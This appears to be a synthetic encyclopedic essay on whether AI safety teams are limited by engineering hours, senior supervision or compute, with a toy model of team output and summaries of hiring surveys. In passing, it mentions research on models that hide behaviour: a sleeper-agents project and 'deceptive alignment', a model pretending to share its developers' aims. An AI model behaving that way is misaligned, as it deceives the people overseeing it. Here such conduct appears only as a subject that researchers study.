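# Junior research engineers on senior-directed AI safety projects

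## Research engineers in AI alignment and the claim that engineering is the shortage

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of the work is conceptual or mathematical. Empirical alignment research uses experiments on real models to test whether they behave as intended and to find ways to make them do so. Research engineers write the code for those experiments and run them. Since about 2021, people at AI companies and nonprofits have said that this work lacks engineers more than it lacks ideas. The best-known statement of that view is Andy Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a short post by an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A shortage of great engineers, however, does not imply that beginners would be useful.

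### What an experiment involves

Most technical safety research falls on a spectrum between the theoretical and the empirical, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. At the theoretical end, people reason about properties that future algorithms ought to have, and many spend their days proving theorems. At the empirical end, teams work directly with current models to find risks and ways to reduce them, which in practice involves a lot of programming.

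In reinforcement learning, a program learns to raise a numerical score called the reward. In a video game the reward can be the points, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for doing well. In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), a podcast interview with two research engineers, Daniel Ziegler, then an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, described how the team used human judgement instead. To teach a simulated hopping leg to do a backflip, they had a person watch two clips of the leg side by side and pick the better attempt. After a few hundred such choices, the system had learned a reward that worked much better than a hand-written one.

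An experiment like this passes through six stages:

1. **Question.** Can a system learn a goal from human judgement when nobody can state the goal as a formula?
2. **Scoping.** Someone reduces the question to an experiment that a person can carry out: one simulated leg, one trick, two clips at a time.
3. **Code.** Someone writes the learning algorithm, the simulated task and the screen on which people make their choices.
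4. **Run.** The team trains the system, usually many times under different settings.
5. **Analysis.** The team works out whether the idea succeeded and, if it failed, whether the idea or the code was at fault.
6. **Write-up.** The team reports the result so that others can check it and build on it.

The three middle stages make up execution, which turns a scoped idea into code, a run and a readable result. Engineers rarely go through them just once and in order. Ziegler spent most of his time writing new code, launching it on different tasks and settings, reading the results and going back to fix something. He tried to keep two projects going so that he could program one while the other ran.

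Analysis is hard. Catherine Olsson, the other engineer in the interview and then at Google Brain, said that an engineer can step through ordinary software to find where it goes wrong, whereas in machine learning a number can come out too big without any single line being at fault. While Ziegler was preparing for his OpenAI interview, he and a housemate lost a week to one function in a software library that silently failed to pass on the signal the program learned from. They found the fault when they turned one term in the training up as far as it would go and nothing changed. Someone less careful might have concluded that the algorithm did not work.

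### Engineers and scientists, leads and contributors

Where an organisation separates the jobs of research engineer and research scientist, the engineer is usually responsible for the code, the experimental runs and much of the analysis, and the scientist for the question and the scoping. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute based in Berkeley, advertises both jobs. Its *Research Engineer* advert lists implementing algorithms, running experiments and analysing results. Its *Research Scientist* advert adds scoping, writing up and ownership of whole research agendas. The roles still overlap. FAR.AI expects engineers to help shape a project's direction and take part in the write-up, and it gives applicants for both jobs the same 72-minute programming assessment.

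Olsson thought job titles were a poor guide and divided the work into four skills: ordinary software engineering, implementing machine-learning algorithms, choosing research directions, and theory. A research engineer mostly implements algorithms, but also does some ordinary software engineering and chooses some research directions. A scientist is more likely to be strong in choosing directions and in theory.

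Career guides for the field drew a related distinction by task. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, separated research leads from research "helpers", who execute the projects that leads propose. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) adapted the scheme and called the helpers contributors. Leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. An empirical lead therefore needs strong research taste (the ability to predict which questions and experiments will be worth the effort) and can get by with moderate programming skills, while a contributor needs strong programming skills and can get by with moderate research taste. DeepMind made a similar distinction in its job titles, requiring a PhD for research scientists but not for research engineers. Either could lead a project after persuading a manager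 and collaborators that it was worth doing, but only scientists were expected to.

Rogers-Smith also warned that nobody can fully separate the two activities, and Ziegler's experience supports this. Ziegler wanted to understand the overall research goal better, partly because it would improve his small decisions, such as which tweak to try next or which number to optimise. Someone carrying out another person's idea makes dozens of these decisions, most of which the other person never sees.

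Engineering and research titles have been merging at the large labs. *Join the team*, an earlier version of Anthropic's careers page, attributed the change to large models, which it said had "dissolved" the boundary between engineering and research. It also described candidates' experience in both as strongly bimodal, with people tending to have either a lot or very little. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) argues that the convergence extends across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Its evidence is mostly job descriptions and companies' accounts of themselves, which show what employers want more reliably than how staff divide their time.

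These labels don't indicate seniority. Here, a junior engineer is someone new to research, typically on a first or second project, whatever their age or software experience. A programmer who joins a safety team after fifteen years at a bank is junior in this sense, and so is a student. In a senior-directed project, an experienced researcher sets the question and general approach, and other people do most of the work.

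### Hiring calls from 2018 to 2020

The earliest of these calls was for researchers. In March 2018, Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that the company's technical safety team was most short of people with a PhD in machine learning or equivalent experience.

By that November, engineers were in demand too. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) listed openings for them at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, at two nonprofits (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ought) and at a research centre in Berkeley. The numbers were tiny. Ziegler had joined OpenAI's safety team in May as its first engineer, and the third was due to start the week after the interview. Not every team was short of engineers, either. Olsson said her group at Google was short of mentoring. There was plenty more to do, she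 said, but the people who knew how to do it were already spending as much time as they wanted on training others.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who led a team at OpenAI, wrote *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. His team was using human feedback to train GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, which produces text by predicting the next word. Christiano described the team as "bottlenecked by excellent researchers and engineers" who were keen on alignment. It had seven members and planned to hire one or two more.

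The post describes the engineering involved. The team needed code for trying new training methods on a very large model, and that code had to stay usable for six to twelve months despite unforeseeable changes. The team also needed software to assign work to about 70 people whose judgements were used in training, and to check the speed and quality of their work. Someone had to watch each training run and work out why a model was learning badly.

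So the stated need went from PhDs in early 2018 to both researchers and engineers in 2020, and then, according to Jones, to engineers in particular. But these were three people speaking for three different teams, which is too few to count as a measured trend.

### The November 2021 post

GPT-3 did surprisingly well at a surprisingly broad range of tasks, Jones argued, and plausibly already had some of the faults people feared in future systems. Solving them in GPT-3 might help to solve them later. Safety researchers who had been limited to predicting what might go wrong could now run experiments. But these experiments needed a lot of custom software, and Jones put the projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Until 18 months before Jones wrote, few people in AI safety had put effort into learning to build such software. Anthropic would always like more researchers, Jones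 said, but a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work, and several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

This account slightly oversimplifies the history. OpenAI's backflip experiment and the job openings of 2018 show that people were running alignment experiments, and hiring engineers for them, well before GPT-3. The argument is stronger on scale. Ziegler and a housemate could build a working version of a published algorithm in a few days. Nobody could build the software around a very large language model that way, and researchers could no longer get as far as they once had with what Jones calls "a thousand-line nested for-loop".

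The post is testimony from someone who was recruiting at the time. Jones did not say how many vacancies or failed searches there were, or name any of the organisations that agreed. When 80,000 Hours updated its 2018 guide in February 2022 to say that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than before, it cited Jones's post as its example, so the update adds less evidence than it might seem to.

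Jones went on to say that Anthropic drew no hard distinction between researchers and engineers. Many engineers, Jones thought, pictured an older arrangement in which researchers make a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. This put them off engineering jobs, Jones said, so they applied for research posts and did badly because interviewers judged them on things they were not best at. Jones offered some anecdotes against that picture. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs of a model's progress in training, while one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different machines call one another. As of November 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers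 because they will do better in the interviews.

Jones suggested that readers wondering whether to apply ask themselves if they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Contributors submit such changes as pull requests, which the library's maintainers review before accepting. Jones liked this test because it resembled daily work at Anthropic. Someone who could get a change into PyTorch, a library that much of the field relies on, could probably get one into Anthropic's own code. The second half of the test was to give a thoughtful answer about AI and the future. The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), numerical computing or machine-learning papers was welcome, but several of the staff had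 one of these or none.

In the comments, one reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, since most people at effective altruism meetups around San Francisco and Boston, where many recruits to AI safety come from, seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that the engineers did not know about the need and lacked numerical and distributed-systems experience, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". Another commenter objected that "great" was vague, and that an engineer could be great in ways the test would miss. Jones replied that the breadth was deliberate. Several engineers in the field had tried and failed to define the quality, and the test was the best description they had of a tacit skill. A third reader pointed out that the test is awkward to take, because thinking of a worthwhile change to a library requires already knowing the library well.

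Anthropic wanted engineers in San Francisco for at least a quarter of their time, and Jones conceded that this certainly lost it some talent. Part of the shortage therefore came from a requirement the company had chosen because it valued the resulting culture.

Whether the claimed shortage of engineers extends to juniors depends on the kind of junior. Jones wrote that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. Some of them may well have been new to research, so the post supports a demand for accomplished programmers who have never worked on a research project. Jones thought that such programmers could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study if they were comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic to the same effect, that machine learning is the easy part to teach and a long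 history of writing code is the hard part. Students and recent graduates have had little time to build that history, and nothing in Jones's post suggests that Anthropic was short of people without it.

The post also does not show that they would be useless. Rogers-Smith cautioned that the pull-request test identifies people whom Anthropic would hire at once and expect to contribute in their first week, but does not measure whether someone could reach that level. Other employers at the time seem to have set lower bars. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A staff member at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, thought that anyone who could implement a transformer, the design underlying most language models, should probably already be talking to Redwood. Jones had planned a companion post on how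 to reach Anthropic's bar, but reported that the subject was much harder than expected.

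## When engineering hours limit a research team, and when they do not

When Jones wrote, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, that a shortage of engineers limited Anthropic's safety work, the claim concerned one employer and one kind of recruit. People who repeat it as a slogan may mean any of four things:

1. On a particular team, engineering hours are the binding constraint. More of them would raise the team's output, and more of anything else would not.
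2. One more engineer would add more than one more researcher.
3. One more junior engineer would add something.
4. What holds for the team holds for the field.

A team that is short of engineering hours can still lose by hiring a beginner, because beginners take up the time of the people who teach them. When an engineer leaves one safety team for another, the move relieves one shortage but creates a second, so the field gains little. The field can also need juniors whom no single team wants, because someone has to train the next decade's senior researchers, but the team that trains them has no guarantee of keeping them.

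### A model of one team

An experiment uses up three things: engineering hours to write and run the code, a senior researcher's hours to scope the work and review it, and compute, meaning time on the chips that train and run models. If none of these can stand in for another, the scarcest one sets the pace. Experiments per week are then the smallest of:

- engineering hours ÷ engineering hours per experiment
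- senior hours ÷ scoping and review hours per experiment
- compute ÷ compute per experiment

A hypothetical team has ample compute, one senior researcher and two engineers. The senior researcher has 20 hours a week and spends 2 on each experiment, which is enough for 10 experiments. The engineers have 72 hours a week between them and each experiment takes 12, so engineering hours limit the team to 6 experiments a week. A third engineer who needed no supervision would raise output to 9, while a second senior researcher who only scoped and reviewed experiments would leave it at 6.

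Now a junior joins who does enough engineering for 1.5 more experiments a week and takes 3 of the senior's hours for questions and code review. The team has enough engineering for 7.5 experiments, and the senior's other 17 hours are enough for 8.5, so output rises to 7.5. A second junior, just as good as the first, raises the engineering limit to 9 but leaves the senior only 14 hours for experiments. That is enough for 7, so output falls from 7.5 to 7.

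Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help) can shift the limit from engineering hours to the senior's time. Suppose they cut engineering time from 12 hours per experiment to 4. The two engineers could then handle 18 experiments a week, but the senior can still handle only 10, so the team finishes 10. Adding even one junior now reduces output, because the 3 hours of supervision lower the senior's limit to 8.5, unless the junior's judgement saves the senior time, for instance by producing a sensible plan and results that need little checking. If that cuts senior time from 2 hours per experiment to 1.5, the senior's remaining 17 hours are enough for about 11.3 experiments.

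| Team | Engineering limit | Senior limit | Experiments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior, two engineers | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| With one junior | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| With two juniors | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| With coding agents, no junior | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| With coding agents and one junior | 22.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| The same, but the junior saves senior time | 22.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

In the last two rows, senior time is the limit, so a junior helps only by cutting the senior's time per experiment by a larger percentage than supervision takes from the senior's week. Supervision here takes 3 of the senior's 20 hours, or 15%, so the junior has to bring the senior's time per experiment from 2 hours to below 1.7. Writing more code does not raise output here. The comparison between engineers and researchers also reverses with coding agents, since a third engineer then adds nothing and a second senior raises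 output from 10 to 18.

Juniors need less supervision as they learn. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who supervises newcomers through fellowships, sets a target of keeping a collaborator on track with a one-hour weekly meeting and some messages. If both juniors on the original team, the one without coding agents, needed only an hour each, output would be 9 and the second junior would be worth having after all. A team that judged them in their first month would wrongly conclude otherwise, although a short placement may end before they need so little supervision.

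The formula doesn't allow for people doing some of each other's work. On the original team, the senior has 8 hours to spare. A senior who could code as fast as the engineers could spend about 7 of those hours coding, which would raise output from 6 to 6.6. So in practice, a shortage tends to mean that seniors write code they would rather hand over, or that engineers make scoping decisions they would rather have checked. Olsson's group at Google was closer to the second case because it was short of mentoring.

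### Compute as the limit

If the team had enough compute for only five runs a week, output would be 5 in every row of the table, and neither juniors nor coding agents would make any difference. Many people think the largest AI companies are in this position. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the labs lack compute for experiments, not researchers. Its evidence includes a guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. That is a large effect, but if compute were the only limit, the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

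Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a more extreme case. Interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, had joined their company, providing 900 times the labour. The researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. For small experiments, however, they said the main constraint is usually the time it takes to code them. One thought that fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, was limited more by talent than by compute.

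Much empirical alignment research consists of small experiments of this kind. Perez tells collaborators to keep them small by using a smaller model where they can, testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full test set, and designing runs that finish in about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening and read the results in the morning. A junior who learns to do this eases a shortage of compute as well as of engineering hours. But results from small models can mislead. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3, so a team that tested the method only on small models could have wrongly dropped it.

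Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, a firm can fairly easily make up for less of one input with more of the other. When it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits output. The formula for the invented team is the extreme case in which σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

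ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and firms bought far more of it per worker. The estimate came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, based on the idea that research may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Those experiments get more expensive as models grow. After correcting for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

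The opposite answers therefore come from the same limited data set, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The authors took OpenAI's 2024 split of compute between research and training, one part to three, and applied it to every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. They also treated all workers as alike and included operations and product staff in their headcounts, so neither estimate isolates the contribution of juniors. More important here, a commenter on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, the forum version of the paper, suggested that the real burden of hiring may be the demand on onboarding and management capacity, not wages. In the invented team, that burden is the 3 senior hours, which don't appear in any payroll figure.

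Later work has not settled the matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some ways it could do so, including better extrapolation from small experiments and progress that needs no experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, treats the 2025 estimates as inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly vary each team's labour and compute, or survey managers. A random trial on a safety team would answer the question far better than any statement by a recruiter.

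### Speed when most ideas fail

The best argument for adding engineers is that most research ideas don't work. If each idea has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five tries and 88% for twenty. A team that can test an idea in one day instead of four is therefore much more likely to have a success by the end of the month, even if it is no better at choosing ideas. The gain is smaller for the invented team. Over two weeks, adding the first junior raises the number of tries from 12 to 15 and the chance of at least one success from 72% to 79%.

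This calculation overstates the value of speed because it assumes that each try succeeds or fails independently. Ideas on one project tend to share assumptions and fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole approach is hopeless, and that otherwise each try succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate is still 10%, but five tries now give a 34% chance of at least one success, twenty give 49%, and no number of tries can raise it above 50%. After the first several failures, the team needs someone who suspects that the approach itself is wrong.

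More tries also mean more false alarms. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of producing a result that looks good, then twenty tries in a hopeless direction have a 64% chance of producing at least one. On most teams, the senior researcher, whose hours are already short, has to find out that the result is spurious. The number of tries also matters little if the team has asked the wrong question. Brando Miranda, who teaches research methods at Stanford, argues that a project needs both speed and a well-chosen direction to succeed (Miranda, 2026).

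Reducing uncertainty as fast as possible is a better aim than running as many experiments as possible, as Steinhardt (2018) argues in *Research as a stochastic decision process*. Many people begin a project with its easy parts, then find that the hard part can't be done and throw the easy parts away. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time, which depends on both how likely a step is to fail and how long it takes.

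In one of Steinhardt's examples, two steps must both succeed. The easy step takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the hard step takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the first step fails, the second can be skipped. Doing the easy step first therefore saves an average of 24 minutes (10% of 240), while doing the hard step first saves 18 (60% of 30), so the easy step should come first. If the hard step took only 2 hours, doing the easy step first would save an average of just 12 minutes, and the hard step should come first.

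That calculation assumes that a failure appears only at the end of a step. If it can appear at any moment, the steps should be compared by their failure rates, ln(1/*p*) ÷ *T*, where *p* is a step's probability of success and *T* is its length in hours. The rate is 0.21 per hour for the easy step and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard step should go first after all, though the difference is small. Steinhardt admits that nobody knows these probabilities in practice and uses rough ranges.

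Testing a step without completing it is often better still. Before building a large dataset, a team can download a few thousand examples and look at them. Before writing a difficult component, it can put in a fake version that uses the right answers, and see whether the rest of the system would work even with those. Perez applied this to language models, where a single message to a chatbot can sometimes answer a question that would otherwise require a large training run. Perez estimates that this kind of care can yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time.

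The invented team's 12 engineering hours per experiment are therefore partly a choice. Good scoping reduces them, and a team that scopes badly will mistake its lack of judgement for a shortage of engineers.

Steinhardt also explains why adding engineers isn't enough. If a project has three steps and ten ways to try each, and the steps depend on one another, there are 1,000 combinations. At 6 experiments a week, trying them all takes 167 weeks, and adding a first junior engineer cuts that to 133. An argument that one way of doing the first step can't work rules out 100 combinations in an afternoon. After a failure, Steinhardt therefore asks why it happened and whether the same reason rules out other approaches. Steinhardt reports going from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months or so, though other changes helped too. As a result, Steinhardt is now usually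 held up by a lack of ideas rather than by the work of implementing them.

### The view that good ideas are the limit

Some people think that the whole field is in that position and has not noticed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the harshest version of this criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that most of the field works on problems where progress is easy instead of the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

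Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, have just finished computer science degrees. Alice works on the hard problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its outward behaviour can't be trusted. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks something easier and gets small but tangible results. Funders can see his results but can't easily tell whether they matter, so Bob stays. Over some years, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not the easier problems were the right ones.

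If Wentworth is right, experiments per week is the wrong measure, and more engineers would help the field do more work it should not be doing. The student clubs that feed the field mostly supply ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who Wentworth thinks lack the skill to start making progress on the core problems. Wentworth believes those problems require roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree. After trying to train people to that level, Wentworth concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

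A side contribution to a research problem has to fit whatever solution the main problem turns out to have. If it doesn't, Wentworth writes in *So you want to make marginal progress* (2025), it "will not be small; it will be completely worthless". Wentworth's example is seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without modern maps. Alice works on the main question, which highway to take, while one friend finds a good route between two towns near the coast and another picks a petrol station there. Alice settles on an inland highway, so both pieces of work turn out useless. The friend who bought snacks has helped, because snacks suit any route. So has the one who noticed that only two passes led through the mountains near Los Angeles and planned a way to the hotel from each.

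Even on this view, engineers have some work to do. One commenter on the post observed that tools for gathering information, such as the microscope, nearly always prove useful in the end. Reliable software for running and checking experiments might be useful for the same reason, though a single experiment on a fault in a current model probably would not be.

Wentworth offers a mechanism and personal experience but no count of projects. He openly assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. The selection effect he describes is plausible, but it would operate in any field where outsiders find it hard to judge which work is important, and many such fields make progress.

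In the comments on the driving story, Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, disputed the assumption that there is one central problem. Greenblatt pointed out that in many fields, most of the work improves small parts that fit together easily. People who build AI systems can improve the training data, the architecture and the hardware separately, and the gains multiply. Medicine and computer chess are similar. Wentworth answered that the central problems of deep learning are already solved, leaving only small ones, but that alignment is not at that stage and present methods will not carry over to superintelligence.

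Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about whether a new paradigm must arrive before AI systems can take over the research from people. Greenblatt doubts it, and estimates that careful, laborious use of present methods, with many experiments, might cut the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Wentworth thinks nobody can hand over safely without first solving the hard problem, because people couldn't tell good research by an AI from research that merely looks good. Neither has data on this. If Greenblatt is right, large amounts of execution are worth having, but it wouldn't follow that engineers are what the field lacks.

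In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez calls many areas of alignment "empirically bottlenecked", meaning that people have talked about a problem for a long time but nobody has turned the talk into an experiment. Perez suggests that what may be missing is the translation from idea to experiment, which is scoping rather than engineering. Perez also names areas where running many experiments helps less. Before Anthropic's "sleeper agents" project, which tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour from a model, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of bad model would be worth building, a question no experiment could have decided. Perez warns juniors that following up whatever looks interesting will probably work less well for them unless a mentor supplies a direction.

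*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis but a tougher conclusion. Africa accepts that empirical work is valuable but thinks the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining "deceptive alignment" (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) precisely enough that a test for it would actually measure it. Three of the five research agendas Africa reviewed state outright that they have not found the right questions. Africa also predicted in March 2026 that AI would almost fully automate well-specified execution within 6 to 12 months, and advised funders to stop paying for implementation capacity. This is the case in the lower half of the table, where extra engineering hours add nothing. The advice depends on the forecast as much as on the diagnosis.

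Africa's advice rules out fewer juniors than it may seem to. Africa would stop funding work to a fixed specification, such as running a standard test on a new model, but would still fund open-ended technical work, including exploratory analysis and adapting an experiment to a new setting. Africa also cites Greenblatt's view that the field is short of "smart executors". A junior who can do open-ended work under a senior's direction saves more of the senior's time than supervision takes, as in the last row.

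## What employers say they lack: public statements, job adverts and interviews

Employers in AI safety publish job adverts that set out duties, requirements and pay, and they tell interviewers whom they cannot find. They do not publish how many engineering or senior hours their experiments take. Since Jones's 2021 post, they have used adverts and interviews to report shortages of people to run experiments, managers for those people, senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and engineers who can get a safety measure into a finished product. A student or recent graduate could fill few of these jobs.

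### Engineers on loan

FAR.AI, the Berkeley nonprofit, began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its four leaders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. FAR offered to recruit and train engineers and assign them to researchers' projects free of charge. It called this "a technical team as a service".

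Engineers would get contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour. They would write reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback, fine-tune language models, or look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The questions came from the four leaders' research agendas. FAR was also trying out the arrangement with the labs of two professors, including Steinhardt. If researchers wanted more help than the team could give, FAR would favour the agendas it thought most promising. This is a very clear example of a senior-directed arrangement, although three of the four leaders were still PhD students.

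Founding FAR took more effort than complaining of a shortage, so it is fairly good evidence that these researchers really wanted engineers. But the founders were also FAR's first customers, and other researchers' interest in a free service doesn't show what they would have given up for it.

FAR was soon limiting its hiring because it had too few managers. Its advert *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, written when it had 12 staff, described a job that would suit someone testing their fit for safety research. But FAR was interviewing only exceptional candidates, and expected to grow faster later in the year, once it had more management capacity.

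### What MATS heard in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS, a programme that trains newcomers by placing them with experienced researchers, interviewed 31 people about what safety teams need. They included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours each. yams (a forum username), Carson Jones and colleagues wrote up the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

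They sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next one, and Perez is their main example. A Connector links experiments to theory and starts new research agendas, as Christiano and Hubinger have done. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is better at managing people and projects or explaining the work. Few people fit one type exactly, and the differences fade with experience.

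In this scheme, a junior engineer on a senior-directed project is an Iterator at the start of a career. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators may at first be content to work on something simply because they have heard it is useful. They become choosier after many experiments and conversations about what matters.

The interviews produced this ranking:

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
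|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, as its funders see it | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the largest companies had a long backlog of experiments they wanted to run, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. The backlog is the most direct evidence in these interviews that execution was holding up work, though the unformulated questions called for scoping. These teams most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, and they set a very high bar for software skill in almost every role. Many developers would risk being overwhelmed by the code at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

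Small organisations had mostly formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for another Connector. Asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee replied that the ideas "would have to be really good", because plenty of people offered ideas that weren't. These organisations wanted Iterators with some experience, though not necessarily a lot, and ranked them above machine-learning engineers. They most wanted people who could choose the next experiment as well as build it, which complicates the claim that the field simply needs engineers. As they approached 20 staff, they began to need managers. Funders saw no lack of talented applicants but would have liked more of them to propose work on existing research directions.

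yams and colleagues are encouraging about beginners. Even inexperienced Iterators, they write, can contribute strongly to a team with a lot of experiments to run. They add, however, that nearly all Iterators had already proved themselves in another field, often as fast-working engineers in industry or academia, and that someone hired from outside could need six months or more of further study. Their inexperienced Iterator is therefore much the same person as Jones's recruit, an accomplished programmer who is new to research.

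In the comments on the post, yams wrote that many interviewees had wished for something like 50 more Iterators, with 10 Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. yams thought each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if not for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, of money. Such an agenda is short of managers, so in the previous section's model it has already reached its senior limit. yams also estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, which roughly fits the interviewees' ratio of five Iterators to each Amplifier.

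A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, objected in the comments that not every big company wanted Iterators most. The team considered managers its most important hire and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The same commenter thought the post undervalued research engineers and said one of the team's recent papers would have been "100% impossible" without them. yams saw little conflict, considering a research engineer to be mostly an Iterator with different technical requirements.

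Another commenter thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The objection still limits what any survey of employers can show. Employers know what would speed up their current agendas, but if Wentworth is right that most of the field works on the wrong problems, their answers are a poor guide to what the field lacks.

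### Supervisors in short supply

By September 2025 some employers were worried about hiring people other than engineers. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the leaders of 38 organisations said they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Engineers are not on the list, but the survey covered AI policy organisations as well as technical ones, so this is only weak evidence that engineers had become easy to find.

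MATS went back to technical employers in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Teichman found that many talented juniors were entering the field but organisations lacked the senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers who lacked the capacity to train people therefore chose candidates who needed hardly any supervision, and relied heavily on trusted colleagues' recommendations. Some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

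Employers still wanted Iterators for technical research at the time, but a majority of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman said in the comments that the labs admitted automation would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years, and were already looking for Iterators who were partly Connectors, or at least had "extreme research taste".

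One reason was that experienced engineers noticed when a coding agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted the code and built on it until someone had to rewrite all of it. The model in the previous section included 3 hours of supervision a week per junior but no time for rewriting. If fixing a junior's agent-written code took the senior 2 more hours a week, a team with coding agents and one junior would run 7.5 experiments a week instead of 8.5, compared with 10 for the same team without the junior.

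This comparison of seniors and juniors comes from what managers told an interviewer, and nobody measured it. Coding agents have improved a lot since late 2025. Better agents make fewer design mistakes that a junior might miss, but they also leave juniors less work.

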